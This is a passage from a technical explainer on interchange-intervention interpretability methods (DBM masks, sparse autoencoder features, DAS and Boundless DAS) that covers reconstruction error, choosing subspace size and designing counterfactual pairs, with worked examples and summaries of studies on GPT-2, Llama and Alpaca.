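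Rounding turns mask values above 0.5 into 1 and the rest into 0. The result depends only on the sign of the logit, so for given logits the temperature T doesn't affect which features are selected. It does affect training. While T is high, the network runs on blends of two activations, and training may settle on a blend that works only because some feature sits halfway between its two values, which no real swap would produce. As T falls, the loss measures something closer to the all-or-nothing swap that the researcher will test at the end. A logit very close to zero, like the 0.02 in the table, can still give a mask value far from both 0 and 1 when training stops, and rounding it then changes the intervention.

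The gradient shows which features can enter the set. Let dᵢ be the direction in activation space that belongs to feature i, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to h′. If the featurizer's inverse is linear, the gradient for one logit is

(1/T) · sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) · (fᵢ(c) − fᵢ(b)) · (g·dᵢ)

A logit therefore changes only if the feature differs between the two inputs and the later layers respond to its direction. If a feature has equal values on both inputs in every training pair, its logit keeps its initial value, and that value determines whether the feature is selected.

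DBM is also limited by its list of features. In the two-dimensional network from the first section, changing A alone required the vector (0, −√2). The second neuron was 0 on both inputs, so no soft or hard mask over the two neurons can produce that vector. If the list instead contains the directions u and v, the mask (1, 0) produces it. A low IIA from DBM can therefore mean that the variable is absent, or only that no features in the list separate it from other variables.

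### Where the method came from

Learned masks began as a way to find out which words a model's output depends on. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to hide as many of a language model's input tokens as possible while keeping the output almost unchanged. The network chose which tokens to hide based on the model's hidden states. A learned vector replaced each hidden token, since a vector of zeros might itself carry information. The researchers also applied such masks to the hidden states of a single layer.

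A small set of parts that suffices for a model's output need not be the set the model used. De Cao and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task in which a model has to determine whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s. An exhaustive search for the smallest input that preserves the answer keeps a single 8, although the model must have counted all the 8s and 1s to be right so reliably. They avoided this problem by basing the decision to hide a token on what the model's hidden states contained.

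*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) applied binary masks to a network's weights to find the ones a subtask needs. It also proposed inverting the mask to test whether those weights are exclusive to that subtask. If they are, a network with only the remaining weights should fail at the subtask but still perform the others.

The next step was to mask single neurons. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) searched an LSTM, an older kind of language model that processes a sentence one word at a time, for neurons that determine whether the model predicts a singular or a plural verb. Setting about 5 of the 1,300 neurons to learned constants at the subject of the sentence switched which verb form the model rated more likely in 88.8% of cases. An extra term in the loss discouraged changes to the model's other predictions. They also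 ran the search 25 times using a variant that intervened at every word. Three neurons were selected in every run, and three others in 32%, 44% and 56% of runs, so the selection depended partly on chance even though the candidate neurons were the same each time.

In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) replaced the learned constants with values from real counterfactual inputs. They wanted to find the components of LLaMA-13B that fetch the value of a variable such as x in a simple arithmetic prompt. Each training example was a triple of an original prompt, an alternate prompt, and the output the model should give after values from the alternate prompt are swapped in. They called each set of triples a desideratum, which is why DBM is also called desiderata-based masking. In one set, the alternate prompt changed the value of x, and the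 model had to give the alternate prompt's answer. In the other, the alternate prompt changed the operation, for example from addition to subtraction, and the model had to keep its original answer.

The second set proved essential. The table gives accuracy on held-out prompts, where an answer counts as correct if its first digit is right.

| Training data for the mask | Answer changes when x changes | Answer stays when the operation changes |
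|---|---|---|
| No swap | 18% | 91% |
| Changes of x only | 93% | 11% |
| Both kinds of change | 84% | 82% |

With only the first set, the mask selected a cluster of feed-forward blocks in late layers. Davies and colleagues suggest that these blocks write the finished answer, which would explain why swapping them transfers the answer whatever caused it to change. With both sets, the mask selected ten of the model's 1,640 components: nine attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, and one feed-forward block. The same ten components worked on multiplication, which was not in the training data, scoring 84% and 91%. A mask's specificity depends on the pairs used to train it, and in large part on those where the swap should change nothing.

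The 2023 mask differs from current DBM in some details. It has no temperature. Davies and colleagues kept the weights between 0 and 1 by clipping them, and a penalty on the number of swapped components pushed most of them to one end. Mueller and colleagues use no such penalty, so nothing in their loss discourages a mask from including features that make no difference. (How large the set should be is a problem of its own.)

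### Sparse autoencoders as a list of features

Neurons and principal components give at most as many features as the activation has entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives many more, often tens of thousands. It is a network with one hidden layer, trained to reproduce activations from a particular site. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature values f, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

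f = ReLU(W_e·(h − β) + γ)

ĥ = W_d·f + β

β and γ are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is a direction dᵢ, so ĥ is β plus the sum of all fᵢ·dᵢ. A feature is active on an input if its value is above zero. The standard training loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ|fᵢ|

averaged over activations from a large body of ordinary text. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second makes every active feature costly, so most values end up at zero. Top-k SAEs drop the second term and instead keep a fixed number of the largest feature values, setting the rest to zero.

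Neither term refers to a concept or to the network's output. But a network may represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, with only a few present at any one token. If each concept has its own direction, a decomposition that uses few directions at a time should still recover the concepts.

### What happens to the reconstruction error

The interchange formula assumes an invertible featurizer, and an SAE is not one. Geiger and colleagues note that the encoder and decoder would form an exact two-way translation if the reconstruction loss were zero, which never happens in practice. There is always an error

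e(h) = h − ĥ

If a researcher encodes both activations, swaps the selected features and decodes the result, the new vector lacks e(h(b)), the base activation's reconstruction error. Even with no features selected, the network continues from ĥ(b) instead of h(b), and its answer may change. The experiment then measures the effect of the SAE's imperfect reconstruction along with the effect of the swap.

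Mueller and colleagues repair this by adding the base input's error back after decoding. With f′ for the list of feature values after the swap, the new activation is

h′ = W_d·f′ + β + e(h(b))

Without a swap, f′ = f(b) and the right-hand side is h(b). A swap changes only the entries of f′ for the features in Π, and each change adds its own multiple of a decoder direction. So

h′ = h(b) + Σ (fᵢ(c) − fᵢ(b))·dᵢ, summed over the features i in Π

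Selecting no features now leaves the activation unchanged, and features inactive on both inputs contribute nothing. If one feature stands for France and another for Japan, changing Paris to Tokyo means removing the first and adding the second, so both must be in Π. A variable with many possible values may therefore need many features, even if each swap uses only a few.

The repair is incomplete at the other extreme. Selecting every feature gives

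h′ = h(c) + e(h(b)) − e(h(c))

and not h(c), as an invertible featurizer would. The error always comes from the base input, so any part of the concept that lies in it can never move.

A small calculation shows what this costs. Let a variable A be +1 on the base and −1 on the counterfactual, and suppose the SAE's features capture a share ρ of its coordinate on both inputs, with the remainder in the error. After a perfect selection of features, the coordinate is

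−ρ + (1 − ρ) = 1 − 2ρ

With ρ = 0.9 the result is −0.8, which later layers will probably treat as −1. With ρ = 0.5 it is 0, a value that A never has. With ρ = 0.3 it is +0.4, so A keeps its original sign and the swap will probably fail, even though the network represents A in a perfectly linear form. A low IIA for SAE features is therefore weak evidence that a variable is absent. Swapping the error as well would recover the missing part, but the error is an undivided vector that may contain many other things, so this has the same problem as full-vector patching.

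### An early test on GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger ran the first study that the benchmark literature cites for DBM on SAE features. They tested whether SAE features in GPT-2 small separate a city's country from its continent. If they do, swapping Tokyo's country features into a prompt about Toronto should make the model place Toronto in Japan, but the model should still complete "Toronto is a city in the continent of" with "North America".

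GPT-2 small is weak at geography, so the researchers put five worked examples in each prompt. They kept only the 40 cities whose names were a single token and whose country and continent the model identified correctly. Pairing these cities gave 1,600 swaps for each of the two variables, and the researchers used 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They made the swaps in the residual stream at the city's name.

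They tested four public SAEs. OpenAI's was a top-k SAE, and Joseph Bloom's had the standard design. Training for the other two, both from Apollo Research, also penalised changes in the language model's output when the rebuilt activation replaced the original. One of these, marked "downstream" in the table, was also trained to match the activations in later layers. The baseline was DBM on neurons, and the upper reference point was DAS, with a mask and a rotation trained together.

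The score in the table averages how often swapping country features changes the country correctly and how often it leaves the continent unchanged. The last column gives the share of country questions that the model still answers correctly when the SAE only rebuilds the activation.

| Features | Score, layer 1 | Score, layer 5 | Countries still known after rebuilding, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94% | 94% | 100% |
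| Neurons | 71% | 73% | 100% |
| OpenAI SAE | 73% | 70% | 95% |
| Bloom SAE | 43% | 64% | 56% |
| Apollo SAE | 54% | 44% | 67% |
| Apollo SAE, downstream | 59% | 44% | 1% |

DAS shows that GPT-2 small represents country and continent in separate subspaces. An SAE whose features spanned those subspaces could have scored as well as DAS, so the shortfall comes from the SAEs. Only OpenAI's SAEs scored as well as the neurons.

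A score of around 70% may reflect very little separation between country and continent. At layer 1, the neuron mask swapped 89% of the neurons, changing the country correctly in 96% of cases but preserving the continent in only 46%. Swapping the whole vector would also change almost every country, and would preserve the continent whenever the two cities share one.

Chaudhary and Geiger do not mention adding the reconstruction error back, and the last column shows how much harm omitting it could do. That can't fully explain the SAEs' results, since OpenAI's SAE preserved 95% of the model's answers and still did no better than neurons. At layer 1, Apollo's downstream SAE preserved only 1% of the country answers when it rebuilt the activations, yet swaps through the same SAE produced the right country 86% of the time. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so I would not rely much on that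 row.

The study covers 40 cities, one small model and SAEs from 2024. The same cities appear in training and test pairs. Mueller and colleagues later added the reconstruction error back and used larger models, but SAE features were still no better than neurons.

### Different dictionaries contain different features

Even if a mask finds a set of SAE features with a high IIA, that set may not be the network's representation of the concept, because another SAE trained on the same activations may not contain those features.

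The number of features a concept takes up depends partly on the SAE, including the size of its dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, recount earlier findings that a feature in a small SAE is often replaced by several narrower ones in a larger SAE, which is known as feature splitting. A general feature can also fail to activate on some examples of its concept. For instance, an SAE may have one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion", and the general feature may not activate on "lion" because the specific one already does. A mask that selects only the general feature will then fail on "lion". Adding the "lion" feature fixes that case, but probably also moves everything else the word means.

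Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs of the same size on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. An algorithm then matched each feature in one SAE to a feature in the other, maximizing the overall similarity between matched directions. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

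For SAEs with about 131,000 features on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared across seeds. For SAEs with about 32,000 features on a block of the much smaller Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%. Even with nine Pythia SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Top-k SAEs, the design that came out best on GPT-2 small, were less stable than SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty. Earlier work on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features shared.

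Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the training loss, which has many local minima. Many features without a counterpart have a clear interpretation, so they aren't simply noise, though features that recur across seeds tend to be easier to explain. *Position* (2025) argues that the field should prioritize the consistency of SAE features.

The 30% figure only slightly weakens localisation claims, because it comes from comparing features one at a time, while an interchange intervention depends on the combined effect of a whole set. For example, pairs of features from two SAEs could span the same plane along axes 50 degrees apart, and their cosine similarity of 0.64 would still fall below the threshold. It is more useful to compare the effects of swaps. A researcher can train masks on SAEs from several seeds and check whether swapping the selected sets gives similar outputs on the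 same input pairs. If it does, the researcher can still claim that this layer holds the variable, but not that particular features do. If it doesn't, the result is specific to one SAE.

### The active features change with the prompt

Even with a single SAE, the features that are active for a word depend on the surrounding words. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with prompts such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". If an SAE broke an activation into its concepts, the adjective should add features for yellow and leave those for shovel active. They built 200 sequences of prompts with up to five adjectives each and recorded which features were active at the noun.

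Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the features that had been active for the bare noun, and the share grew with the number of adjectives. Some loss is unavoidable in top-k SAEs, because a newly active feature has to displace another, but the researchers found similar trends in SAEs without a fixed limit on active features. They also found similar trends in an SAE design meant to prevent the "lion" problem, so that problem is unlikely to be the main cause.

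Counting features as on or off often overstates the loss. Among the lost features that had been active in earlier layers, about 80% were close to their activation threshold at the noun, and only a few were far below it. Some of the change may be real, since a network could well process "shovel" differently after "yellow". Bolik and colleagues do not determine how much of the change comes from the network and how much from the SAE.

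A feature that is inactive on both inputs adds nothing to a swap, so a mask trained on one prompt format may select features that do little in another. The experiment did not test masks, and the features that become inactive may not be the ones that carry a given variable. Still, this possibility is a good reason to measure IIA on prompt formats not used to train the mask. Without that test, the researcher can only claim that the selected features represent the concept in the training format.

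### Why researchers use SAEs anyway

SAEs are still attractive in practice because building the dictionary requires no labels, counterfactual pairs or causal model. The same SAE can then be used for every variable at its site. Mueller and colleagues used public collections of SAEs for Gemma and Llama models, so they only had to train the masks.

An SAE feature can also be interpreted individually, unlike a column of a DAS matrix. A researcher can look up the texts on which the feature is active and describe what they have in common. If a mask for "country" selects a feature that is active on names of currencies, the training pairs may not have separated country from other concepts.

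The more ambitious hope is that SAEs can suggest variables nobody had thought of. DAS and DBM test for a variable that the researcher has already written into a causal model, but a researcher can examine an SAE's features without a causal model. An unexpected feature that is active on exactly the inputs where the network makes some mistake might point to an intermediate step missing from the hypothesis. The researcher could then add that step to the causal model and test it with swaps like any other variable. Since any one SAE misses interpretable features that an SAE trained with another seed would find, it would make sense to examine several.

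The experiments in this section don't test that hope, because in each one the researchers started with a variable they had already chosen. Mueller and colleagues likewise limit their negative finding to SAEs as featurizers for known causal variables.

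## Choosing how many features to use

The researcher has to choose k, the number of directions to swap, before running DAS. The swap transfers only part of the variable if k is too small, and it can transfer other variables as well if k is too large. At k = d, it copies the whole vector.

Suppose a network stores a variable with three possible values as the corners of an equilateral triangle, and later layers use the value whose corner is nearest to the activation. There are six possible changes from one value to another. A swap along a single direction gets at most three of them right, because a direction nearly parallel to one side of the triangle is far from parallel to the other two. Two directions span the triangle's plane and get all six right. If a second variable is stored at right angles to that plane, adding a third direction may transfer that variable's value too.

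*RAVEL* measured this trade-off in Llama 2 7B, using attributes of entities such as cities. Its Cause score is the share of swaps that change the intended attribute to the counterfactual's value, such as changing a city's continent from Europe to Asia. Its Iso score is the share that leave the model's answers about other attributes unchanged. *RAVEL* varied the size of the swapped set from about 1% to 50% of the available features, and larger sets generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. The best method, a version of DAS trained for both goals, did well with about 4% of the dimensions, or roughly 160 of 4,096.

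Copying too much of the vector lowers scores more for some variables than for others. In the multiple-choice task of Mueller and colleagues, with Gemma 2 2B, full-vector patching at its best layer scored 77% for the position of the correct answer, while DAS scored 93%. For the answer letter, full-vector patching scored 100% and DAS scored 97%. The 100% means little, because the network predicts its next token from the last token's vector in the last layer, so copying that vector is bound to transfer the answer.

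### How many directions control needs

The smallest k that lets a swap control a variable may differ from the number of dimensions the network uses for it. In the triangle example, a dataset that contains only the values 1 and 2 needs just one direction, parallel to the side between those corners, even though the network uses two dimensions. The result of a sweep over k therefore depends on the dataset as well as the network.

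If a network stores each of a variable's n values as a single point, the points span at most n − 1 dimensions, so n − 1 directions are enough. A carry needs one direction, and the position of the correct answer among four options needs at most three. But a network may store the same value differently in different contexts, and controlling the variable across all contexts can then take more directions.

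When a small k scores well, it is tempting to conclude that DAS has isolated the concept in a compact form. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a reason for caution. They measure how far a swap moves the log odds of the counterfactual's answer over the base input's answer. Write q for the gradient of these log odds with respect to the activation, and Δ, as before, for the difference between the two activations. Averaging over pairs gives a matrix

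M = average of ½(q·Δᵀ + Δ·qᵀ)

To first order, swapping the k columns of W has an average effect of tr(WᵀMW), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This lies between the sum of M's k smallest eigenvalues and the sum of its k largest. Patching the full vector has an average effect equal to the sum of all the eigenvalues. If some eigenvalues are negative, patching a few directions can move the output further than patching the whole vector, because it can leave out directions that move the output the opposite way.

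Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example with Δ = (1, 0) and q = (1, 1). The eigenvalues are 1.207 and −0.207, so patching the full vector has an effect of 1 (their sum), and patching the single direction with the largest effect gives 1.207. Patching along Δ, the direction in which the variable changes, also gives 1. The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between Δ and q, so patching along it moves the activation partly along the second coordinate, where the two inputs don't differ.

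When the log odds of every pair respond to the same direction, M has only one positive and one negative eigenvalue, and the rest are zero. The largest possible effect is then the same for every k from 1 to d − 1 and drops only at k = d. A sweep over k scored by effect size could therefore be flat regardless of how many dimensions the network uses. This is less visible in IIA, which measures only whether the answer changed as predicted.

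### The benchmark's settings

Mueller and colleagues treat k as a hyperparameter, setting it by hand for each variable instead of learning it. One of their tasks, indirect object identification, uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The task's two variables are the position and the name of the subject, John.

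| Variable | k | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct answer | 16 | None |
| Carry in addition | 16 | None |
| Subject's position, subject's name | 32 each | None |
| Country, continent or language of a city | d/8 (288 in Gemma 2 2B, 512 in Llama 3.1 8B) | Experiments in *RAVEL* |
| Answer token | d/2 (1,152 in Gemma 2 2B, 2,048 in Llama 3.1 8B) | Token embeddings live in a higher-dimensional space |

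Neither stated reason is conclusive. An eighth is about three times the 4% with which *RAVEL*'s best method did well. Token embeddings need many dimensions because the vocabulary is large, but the answers in the multiple-choice task are single letters. By the counting argument above, 26 letters need at most 25 directions if each letter is one point. A generous k is safer if the aim is to avoid missing the variable, and the researchers say they didn't search hyperparameters exhaustively for any baseline. Their sizes are sensible starting points, but they don't measure how large these variables are.

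### What the parameter count implies

A larger k also gives the search more freedom to fit its training data. W has d·k entries. Requiring unit length and right angles imposes k(k + 1)/2 conditions on them. Rotating the columns within their subspace changes no swap, which removes another k(k − 1)/2. The number of free parameters is what remains:

d·k − k(k + 1)/2 − k(k − 1)/2 = k(d − k)

Gemma 2 2B has d = 2,304. Mueller and colleagues trained on about 300 multiple-choice examples, according to their list of training settings (their main text gives about 100).

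| k | Free parameters | Parameters per example, with 300 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,303 | 8 |
| 16 | 36,608 | 122 |
| 288 | 580,608 | 1,935 |
| 1,152 | 1,327,104 | 4,424 |
| 2,304 | 0 | 0 |

The count peaks at k = d/2, which is the benchmark's setting for the answer token. It then falls, because choosing k directions to swap is the same as choosing d − k directions to leave alone. At k = d there is nothing to choose, so full-vector patching can't overfit.

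Even a single direction could overfit here. The differences Δ of 300 pairs span at most 300 of the 2,304 dimensions. If they are linearly independent, some direction gives the pairs coordinates in any chosen proportions, including proportions that match random labels. At least 2,004 dimensions remain in which the search can tilt this direction towards something that later layers respond to. Gradient descent may never find such a solution, and the resulting shifts may be too small to change any answers, so the parameter count doesn't prove overfitting. But it does make a high IIA on the training pairs very weak evidence that the variable exists.

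The reported IIA must therefore come from pairs not used in training. The inputs in those pairs should also be new, because the search may have fitted the particular inputs it was trained on. *RAVEL* has two stricter splits. One assigns half of the entities to training and a quarter each to validation and testing, so the test entities never appear in training. The other splits prompt templates in the same way. Data used to choose k can't be reused for the reported score either, so a researcher needs separate validation and test sets.

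A held-out test detects memorisation but not the excess effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz describe, because a direction can generalise well even when part of its effect comes from the training objective. They scored their directions on test pairs, and in one typical case DAS moved the output further than full-vector patching on all 100 pairs.

### Sweeping over k

The simplest way to choose k is to train DAS at several sizes, usually doubling each time, and compare their IIA on the validation set. A good rule is to take the smallest k whose IIA is within a stated tolerance of the best. This is better than taking the k with the highest IIA, which favours large subspaces whenever the extra directions don't lower the score. If the scores at k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 are 61%, 78%, 90%, 91% and 92%, a tolerance of two points gives k = 4.

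The tolerance shouldn't be smaller than the noise in the measured IIA. With 100 validation pairs, an IIA of 90% has a standard error of 3 points, so the gap between 90% and 92% could easily be chance. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is just under 1 point. The validation pairs also have to include changes in other variables. Otherwise, swapping too many features won't lower the IIA, the same problem as with the masks trained on a single kind of change.

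Researchers can also judge a sweep by a criterion other than IIA. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) compares subspaces for different categories after removing a shared "decision subspace". To choose the rank of that shared subspace, the researchers tried ranks 1 to 4 on three models. The remaining overlap between categories changed by at most 0.08 for any model, but its correlation with the measured effects of interventions was highest at ranks 1 and 2. The correlation weakened at ranks 3 and 4 and in some cases changed sign, so they chose rank 2.

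Publishing the whole sweep is good practice because it shows readers which conclusions depend on the choice of rank. Choosing the rank at which a correlation peaks and then reporting that correlation would be circular if the researchers had no other argument for that rank, but they also point out that the top one or two principal components carry nearly all the decision-related variance.

### Learning the size: Boundless DAS

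A full sweep over k takes a lot of compute when d is large. A vector with 1,024 entries would need a separate DAS run for every k up to 1,024, and testing only some values could miss real structure. *Interpretability at Scale* introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k together with the rotation.

Boundless DAS learns a full d × d rotation and gives each variable a block of neighbouring coordinates in the rotated space. Variable j's block lies between two boundaries, b_j and b_{j+1}, which training can move. Coordinate i gets the mask value

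Mᵢ = σ((i − b_j)/β) · σ((b_{j+1} − i)/β)

where σ and the mask values work as in DBM. The first factor is close to 1 well above the lower boundary and the second is close to 1 well below the upper one, so their product is high only inside the block. The temperature β falls from 50 to 0.1 during training, after which the researchers round the mask to zeros and ones. With boundaries at 0 and 16, the mask sharpens like this:

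| Coordinate | β = 50 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 17 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 40 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A boundary gets a gradient only from coordinates whose mask values change when it moves. At β = 50 these include distant coordinates, so the block can grow or shrink a long way, while at β = 0.1 they include only the boundary's immediate neighbours. Two boundaries can replace thousands of separate logits because the rotation can place the useful directions next to one another.

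The published loss is cross-entropy alone, so it penalizes extra coordinates only if swapping them spoils the predicted output. Harmless extra coordinates can remain in the block, so the learned width works but may not be the smallest that does. Adding an explicit size penalty, such as λ·(b_{j+1} − b_j)/d, would push the block towards the smallest size that works.

Later results from the indirect-object task fit this reading. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Boundless DAS did about as well as ordinary DAS at finding where an attention layer's output encodes a name's position, using 14.88% of the dimensions. It did better than ordinary DAS for the name of the indirect object, but it used 46.87% of the dimensions, while ordinary DAS was fixed at 20. If the vector has 768 entries, as in GPT-2 small, 46.87% is 360 dimensions. The larger block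 may have captured something that 20 dimensions miss, but its size doesn't show how many of the 360 were necessary.

### The price-tagging experiment

*Interpretability at Scale* tested the method on Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters trained to follow instructions. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave the item's price. Alpaca answered 85% correctly. The researchers compared four causal models that solve the task. They trained on 20,000 examples at seven layers and a range of token positions, with three random starts, and kept the best one.

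| What the causal model stores | Highest IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 90% | 50% |
| The results of both bound checks | 86% | 50% |
| The midpoint between the bounds | 70% | 60% |
| The two bounds as a single interval | 72% | 60% |

The two causal models based on bound checks clearly fit Alpaca better. (Their IIA can exceed the model's accuracy because a swap occasionally puts the network in a better state than its own run did.)

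The researchers sampled 100 runs to see how the block sizes changed. In some runs the block shrank to nothing, which they took to mean that the method had found no significant causal role at that site. In the others, each variable ended up with 5–10% of the space, and the IIA held steady as the block shrank. Alpaca's vectors have 4,096 entries, so this is roughly 200 to 400 dimensions for a variable with only two values. The researchers conclude that a variable needs only a small fraction of the space. The results support that fraction as an upper limit, because the experiment did not test progressively smaller blocks and one direction might have done nearly as well.

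A subspace of that size has between 0.8 and 1.5 million free parameters, and the training examples had only yes-or-no targets. The more convincing evidence comes from changing the task after training. A rotation trained with the bounds fixed at 5.49 and 8.49 dollars reached an IIA of 94%, and 95% when tested with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. The highest IIA for the two-check model was 83% when the prompt began with an irrelevant sentence or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

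The same transfer tests exposed a false positive that might have been mistaken for partial success. Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 69% on a model with random weights, which could not do the task at all. Always giving the most frequent answer would have scored 66%. The IIA of that run fell to 0% on every transfer test.

Like any low DAS score, a block that shrinks to zero is only weak evidence that the variable is absent. Stanford's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023) acknowledges that its method can rank hypotheses but can't show what it means when one fails. Later work, including *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, has still adopted automatic sizing because it is convenient.

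### Penalties on masks

For DBM, the equivalent of choosing k is deciding how strongly to discourage large masks. The simplest penalty adds the mask values to the loss:

L = cross-entropy + λ·Σ sᵢ

Raising sᵢ now lowers the total loss only if it lowers the cross-entropy by more than λ per unit. The penalty therefore gradually removes features that don't affect the cross-entropy, whose logits would otherwise stay at their initial values.

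*RAVEL* penalises the logits instead, with λ·Σ|mᵢ|. This pulls each logit towards zero, where the mask value is 0.5, not 0. The penalty still excludes features with little effect on the output, because their mask values stay near 0.5 and *RAVEL* selects only features whose values end up close to 1. It would be much less effective in a method that selects everything above 0.5, since a feature with a weakly positive logit would still be selected. *RAVEL* varies λ to produce the different feature sizes in its comparison of Cause and Iso.

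Mueller and colleagues did not penalise the size of their feature masks, but they did use a penalty in the benchmark's other track, which is about finding the connections a network needs for a task. One method in that track learns a mask over connections, and they chose its λ from six values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁷ on a validation set. They could have done the same for features. Without a penalty, the number of features in a mask depends partly on the starting logits and is a poor measure of the variable's size. The lack of a penalty also complicates comparisons with DAS, which had exactly 16 directions for the carry, while a mask could include any number of features.

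Using a penalty means choosing λ instead of k, and λ needs the same validation. A penalty can also remove useful features. If two sparse features carry the same information in the training prompts, the penalty favours keeping only one. If that feature is inactive in a new prompt format, the swap fails, even though the discarded feature might have worked.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a way to find subspace sizes without a causal model. The method rotates the activation space, divides it into blocks, and estimates the mutual information between each pair of blocks, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It divides this by the pair's total number of dimensions, so that blocks don't merge just because they are large, and then merges pairs for which the result is high. Because the sizes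 come from statistical dependence in the activations, a block isn't guaranteed to match a variable the network uses, and a researcher would still have to test the blocks with swaps.

### Whether every layer should have the same k

Mueller and colleagues use one k per variable across all layers of a model. This keeps the comparison simple, but it can distort a layer profile, the curve of IIA against layer. Suppose layer 5 stores the three-valued variable as a triangle and layer 10 stores it as three evenly spaced points on a line. With k = 1, swapping works for at most half of the value changes at layer 5 and for all of them at layer 10. The variable would appear to emerge between the two layers, although only its shape has changed. With k = 2, IIA is 100% at both layers.

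*RAVEL*'s results for a city's country show how hard real profiles are to interpret. Multi-task DAS had a fairly high Cause score from layer 8 onward, but its Iso score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. *RAVEL* interprets this as the network gradually separating the country from other attributes. That is plausible, but the curve alone can't show whether a subspace of a different size would have separated them earlier.

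Choosing k separately at each layer removes this handicap, but each layer's score is then the best of several attempts, which inflates noisier scores the most. A fresh test set corrects the reported scores, and plotting the chosen k below the IIA shows where the two change together. The same checks apply to Boundless DAS, since it learns a different width at each site. Where that width has shrunk to zero, the swap does nothing, but the IIA on a yes-or-no task can still be around half because the unchanged answer is correct for some pairs.

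A quicker check is to plot the profile at two or three fixed values of k. If the peak stays at the same layer, the choice of k probably isn't responsible for it. If the peak moves, the researcher can report a range of layers but has no good reason to name a single one.

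## Designing counterfactual pairs that isolate one variable

An IIA score describes a set of features and a set of test pairs together. Suppose that for two variables, X and Y, swapping either one should give the same output on every pair in the dataset:

H(b | X ← c) = H(b | Y ← c) for every pair (b, c) in D

If the predicted outputs for X and Y are the same on every pair, any set of features has the same IIA for both. A score of 100% would be equally good evidence for each, and a better search method or more pairs of the same kind wouldn't help. The only remedy is to add pairs on which the two predictions differ.

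### Separating an answer's position from its letter

A model that answers a multiple-choice question might represent the correct option's position or its letter. If the options are always labeled A, B, C and D in that order, the fourth option is always D, so no swap can separate the two variables.

Mueller and colleagues break this link by changing both the correct option's position and the letters. One of their base questions states that salmon meat is pink, asks for its colour, and lists A. gray, B. black, C. white and D. pink, so the answer is D. The counterfactual asks the same question with the options E. gray, Z. black, F. pink and L. white, so the answer is F. Swapping the counterfactual's position into the base question should change the answer to C, the third option. Swapping in the counterfactual's letter should change the answer to F, even though no base option has that label.

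The table compares this pair with two simpler ones that use the same base question.

| What differs in the counterfactual | Its options | Answer after swapping position | Answer after swapping letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | A. gray, B. black, C. pink, D. white | C | C |
| Letters | E. gray, Z. black, F. white, L. pink | D | L |
| Position and letters | E. gray, Z. black, F. pink, L. white | C | F |

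If a pair differs only in position, a position swap and a letter swap should give the same output. If it differs only in letters, the two swaps should give different outputs, but the position swap should leave the answer at D, so a swap with no effect would also pass the test for position. Only changing both the position and the letters gives different outputs for a position swap, a letter swap and a swap with no effect.

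Mueller and colleagues use all three kinds of pair and average the results. Features that hold only the letter would pass the test for position on every pair where just the position differs and fail on the others, so they would average 33%. A swap with no effect would also average 33%, because it would pass only on pairs where just the letters differ.

Even the combined change does not separate every variable. Both versions of the salmon question begin with the same words, so the third option starts at the same token in each. A model that stored this token's position in the prompt would behave like one that stored "third option". Pairing different questions, as Muratore and Mathis do, can separate these two variables if the questions differ in length.

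### The carry that may be a tens digit

The carry in two-digit addition shows how a careful choice of pairs can still mislead. Half of Mueller and colleagues' addition pairs are random. The other half change the carry and keep as much else as possible the same, to reduce the risk that a swap has unintended effects. An example is 17 + 75 as the base and 11 + 71 as the counterfactual, where the carry goes from 1 to 0, the tens digits stay the same, and both answers end in 2. (The paper's main text describes these pairs as leaving the carry unchanged, but its own example changes it, in line with the appendix.)

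Swaps in Llama 3.1 8B seemed to locate a carry at the last token in the middle layers on the carry-only pairs, but failed completely on the random pairs. The reason becomes clear when we work out what result each kind of pair would give if the features held something other than the carry. The random pair here is 17 + 25 with 30 + 47, from the first section.

| What the swap transfers | 17 + 75, swapped with 11 + 71 | 17 + 25, swapped with 30 + 47 |
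|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92 | 42 |
| The carry | 82 | 32 |
| The sum of the ones digits | 82 | 37 |
| The front part of the answer | 82 | 72 |
| The whole answer | 82 | 77 |

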